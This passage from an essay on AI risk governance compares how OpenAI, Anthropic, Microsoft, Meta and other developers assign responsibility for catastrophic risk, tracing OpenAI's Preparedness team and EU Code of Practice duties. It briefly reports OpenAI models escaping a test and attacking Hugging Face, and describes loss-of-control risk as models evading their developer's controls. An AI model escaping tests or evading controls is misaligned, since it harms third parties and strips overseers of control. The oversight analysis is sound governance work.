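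Companies can also change their frameworks faster than anyone scores them. In February 2025 xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies. By August it had changed this to "may notify", and SaferAI lowered its score for escalation. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version that SaferAI had scored, so its figures in the table describe an old policy, although the current one keeps the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic explained its reasons for the change at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with xAI and Google DeepMind, which had weakened some commitments without a clear explanation.

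The review covers only companies that had published a framework. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had made the same pledge in Seoul but had not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the pledge nor published a framework.

### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI came closest to building a central team for catastrophic risks, and the team's history shows how much can change while a published score stays the same. Roth (2023), in *OpenAI forms new team to assess 'catastrophic risks' of AI*, reported in October 2023 that the company was forming a Preparedness team. Its founder was Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team assessed models for dangers ranging from cyberattacks and persuasion to biological weapons and models acting on their own. This gave it a wider view than a team studying only one of these dangers, but it also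 ran tests itself, which a central risk team would mostly leave to others.

Mądry led the team for less than a year. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI had moved him to another job in its research organisation in July 2024. A former senior employee told the newsletter Obsolete that the move was particularly alarming because Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the team's daily work. In April 2025 Candela disclosed on LinkedIn that he had left the post weeks earlier to become, in his words, an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare.

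OpenAI had not publicly announced either departure, whereas a bank that followed the Basel Committee's principles would have disclosed the departure of a CRO. Both moves may have had innocent reasons. Candela said he wanted to build things again after years in management. But two heads of the same risk team had left within about nine months, and a board member would have had good reason to ask each of them why.

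By the time Candela left, OpenAI had already divided the work among several teams, with separate work on capabilities, tests and safeguards, a spokesperson told Obsolete. The company had put "all governance" under its Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group and decided which safeguards a model needed. The chair was to rotate every year, to balance continuity with fresh perspectives.

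Agarwal's job resembled a CRO's in some respects, since her committee brought together reports from several teams. But a one-year term is a weakness, because a chair who will soon need another job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who might offer it. The heads of risk at HBOS had the same reason. A one-year term also gives the chair little time to learn which teams' reports to distrust.

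A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was never clear what the company had promised, whether it had done it, or who was working on it. This is one anonymous account. A central risk team that kept a register of the company's promises, with an owner for each, could have answered all three questions quickly.

### Safety moves into research

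In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. Five months later the company reorganised again. The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in that role, and Saachi Jain became interim head.

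Chen told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. According to WIRED, he also wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had become much shorter. Faster releases are a good reason to involve safety staff early, because a team that first sees a model a week before launch has little time to address any problems. They are also a reason to worry about who those staff answer to, because an objection is more inconvenient when the next launch is only weeks away.

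In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI disputes. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* notes that the reported disbanding came days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. According to the Financial Times, senior staff within existing teams had taken over responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

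On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, which had covered the Financial Times report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its article.

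The two accounts differ less than they seem to. In both, senior people are responsible for separate subjects. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team, which depends on details that neither gives, such as whether they meet, share staff or write a joint report. OpenAI's answer did add something important by naming, for the first time, the executive to whom the subject leads report.

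The company was also losing people who knew how the old arrangements worked. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Agarwal, who left in July, Heidecke, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Joshua Achiam. Critics often also cite the teams OpenAI dissolved earlier: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness that October, and Mission Alignment, which Achiam had led, in February 2026. These were mainly research and advisory groups, so their closure is weaker evidence about central risk management than the changes at Preparedness. Superalignment is still relevant to how such teams are resourced, because OpenAI had pledged it a fifth of the company's computing power and, according to Obsolete, Fortune reported that the team never received what was promised.

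### What has changed since August

In September, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the main method of training language models on human feedback, joined the board of the OpenAI nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. He had left OpenAI in 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model might threaten the people who built it. The committee can halt a release, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired it since 2024.

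Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there was a meaningful risk of losing control of AI "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He presented his appointment as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and asked people to judge all developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

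A director with Christiano's knowledge can ask much better questions about a test than most outside directors. But he cannot replace a central risk team, because the committee still depends on what the company's staff prepare. A more expert committee would gain more from a good central risk team, because its members could make use of the details.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announces that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assessors work in a secure environment on site. The arrangement has rules on resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publishing the results.

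These rules deal with several of the problems outside experts usually have. On-site assessors can examine confidential systems without taking copies away, and the right to publish makes it harder for the company to suppress a bad finding. Their role is still closer to that of an auditor than of a central risk team. They can check whether a monitoring system works, but they can't be expected to notice in day-to-day work that two divisions have each assumed the other is fixing a fault in it.

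### Should one team cover every subject?

As in the Preparedness dispute, any large developer will have to decide whether to divide risk work by subject or keep it in one team. One reason to divide it is that different risks require different expertise. Someone who can judge whether a model helps to make a pathogen usually can't judge whether it can break into a bank's network. A subject lead who works beside the engineers can also get a safeguard changed while the model is still in training. The Next Web, though critical of OpenAI's reorganisation, acknowledges that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them.

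OpenAI's decision to slow its Astra model in August also suggests that the divided structure can produce caution. It is hard to tell how strong this evidence is, because the company has not disclosed who made the decision, and regulators and reporters were watching it after the Hugging Face attack only weeks earlier. A similar decision made under less scrutiny would be more informative.

The main argument against dividing the work by subject is that risks combine across subjects. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company tolerates a combined 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe of a given size. Its cyber lead estimates the residual risk of a new model at 0.9%, and its biology lead estimates 0.3%. Each figure is within the limit, but the total could be as high as 1.2%. The company's filter engineers have time for only one improvement before the launch, which could lower either the cyber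 risk to 0.5% or the biological risk to 0.2%.

| Engineers work on... | Cyber risk | Biological risk | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.9% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| the biology filter | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| the cyber filter | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Only work on the cyber filter brings the total within the limit. Both leads will ask for the engineers, and unless someone compares the two leads' estimates on a common scale, the engineers may go to whoever asks first.

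Dividing work by subject can also leave gaps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The three subject leads the spokesperson listed cover the first two and part of the last, but none is responsible for manipulation. Loss of control is much broader than AI that improves itself, because it includes models that evade their developer's controls or commit what would be theft if a human did it.

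This gap may only reflect the brevity of a press statement, since OpenAI may well have other leads whom the spokesperson did not mention. The three subjects named are roughly those for which the framework's risk levels are most developed. OpenAI describes its levels for loss of control as exploratory, except those for self-improvement, and thinks monitoring after release is the best defence against manipulation. Still, the attack on Hugging Face began with models that escaped from a test. It would be strange if OpenAI had a clear owner for nearly every severe risk but not for loss of control, which had just caused its worst incident.

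The Next Web reports a separate objection to the July merger, which is that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product than one outside it. The newsletter aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, points out that the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. If Jain wanted to warn the chief executive that research was moving too fast, the warning would ordinarily go through two research executives.

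The reporting line is a more serious problem than the division of work by subject. Jain could solve most of the second problem by combining her leads' estimates into one total and giving every risk an owner. With a small staff for that task, OpenAI would have both specialists and a view of its overall risk. But Jain can't change the reporting line herself, because her superiors would have to give up control over her team. The company could move the person who combines the leads' findings out of research and leave the leads where they are.

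OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). Whoever judges that a model has reached this level can therefore stop the research division's most important project, which will be harder for someone who works for that division.

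### OpenAI and the EU's rule on separate duties

Under the EU's Code of Practice, the executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also run research or product development. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's public summary of how it complies with the Code, so it is the natural place to look for that executive. The table compares the Code's four responsibilities with what the document provides.

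| Responsibility | What OpenAI's framework provides |
|---|---|
| Oversight | The board of OpenAI Ireland, for EU purposes; the Safety and Security Committee also receives major changes to the framework |
| Ownership of risks | OpenAI Ireland is responsible for complying with the Code; no executive named |
| Support and monitoring | The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations; no executive named |
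| Assurance | Legal and compliance reviews; no internal auditor named |

OpenAI assigns responsibility mostly to legal entities. Its Irish subsidiary is responsible under the Code, and its main US operating company is responsible under California's law. The framework mentions a Head of Safety Systems, a Head of Preparedness, a Chief Compliance Officer and others, but only as people who may propose changes to it. It refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail on deployment decisions.

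There are several possible candidates for the monitoring role. Neither Glaese, whose job combines research and safety, nor Chen, who runs research, would meet the Code's test. Jain is a better candidate, but the Code calls for a member of top management, and she has at least two executives between her and the chief executive. The job she took over has also included work on how to align models and reward them in training, so it is partly a research and development job. The Chief Compliance Officer would be clearly separate from research, but the framework gives that officer no role in assessing models.

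OpenAI may still be complying with the Code, which lets companies divide the four responsibilities in other ways. The fuller version of the framework that the EU's AI Office receives may also name someone. The public can't tell whether it does, and a researcher at OpenAI won't know whom to warn unless the company has told its staff separately.

OpenAI promises to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. If the framework had named the head of Preparedness as the responsible executive, OpenAI would have had to explain publicly why that person had moved to another job. Because the framework named nobody, OpenAI could reorganise its safety work in July without changing the document. Regulators could close this loophole by requiring the public version to give the job titles of the responsible executive and that person's superior.

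Investors may eventually learn more than the public does now. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to The Next Web. Once it is listed, US securities rules will require its yearly statement to shareholders to describe the board's role in overseeing risk. Such statements are often vague and mainly about risks to investors, but a company that misleads shareholders in one can face lawsuits.

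### Who coordinates risk at other developers

Anthropic concentrates more responsibility in one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, than the other developers do. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from the policy they scored whether the officer belonged to the first line or the second. The officer's powers under the current policy do not make this clear either.

Anthropic's earlier policy also let employees report violations to the risk officer anonymously, and the company promised a way to take complaints about the officer to members of the board. It promised not to use contracts that would stop former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Other developers should adopt these provisions whether or not they appoint a similar officer.

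At the biggest technology companies, AI risk work seems to depend on existing company-wide structures. Microsoft was the only one of the twelve to designate risk owners explicitly, and it chose senior executives. It also placed its AI framework under its ordinary corporate governance, including independent internal audit, and promised to review the framework every six months. The framework therefore had recognisable first and third lines of defence, but little of a second line. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer might fill that gap, but the framework did not clearly define the officer's duties.

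Google DeepMind referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming any. Its governance score of 12% probably understates what it has in place. If Google, like most large technology companies, has a risk management team, that team may cover some of DeepMind's work. But if outsiders do not know which body is responsible, they cannot ask it what it did after an incident.

Amazon specified that if a model crosses one of its critical thresholds, the staff who ran the tests report this to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Sending the report to all three at once is a simple and useful safeguard, because the head of model development cannot keep it from the other two. It does not help when a model scores just below the threshold or when several smaller risks add up to a large one, which is when a company most needs a central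 risk team.

In its framework, Meta mentioned a leadership team that would make decisions about its models and outside experts it would consult where relevant. SaferAI scored these arrangements at 25% on each of three criteria, which were having a risk committee, having an advisory committee and being able to challenge management. Meta's framework was stronger on the risks, describing in detail how a catastrophe might unfold. A central risk team could have built a good risk register from these descriptions, but Meta did not commit to having such a team.

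NVIDIA had several of the tools a central risk team would use. It described a repository of possible hazards linked to the company's systems, interviews with engineers about early warning signs, and regular safety drills. These resemble a risk register and the workshops that Hydro One's CRO ran. NVIDIA would mainly have to specify who runs them and who receives the results.

Naver's framework outlined a complete chain from a risk management working group to the board or its risk management committee, which makes the final decisions. Naver also committed to testing models every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. But it scored only 18% for governance, partly because the framework explained very little about how information would get from the working group to the board. If the group reports only when managers ask it to, the directors could make decisions without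 knowing about the most important risks.

The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, delegated authority over risk to the chief scientist, and SaferAI gave the company 25% for having something like an executive risk officer. If the chief scientist also leads research, as people with that title usually do, then the same person is responsible for building the models and judging their risks. A company in that position would do better to give the risk role to an executive with less technical knowledge and hire two good evaluators to help.
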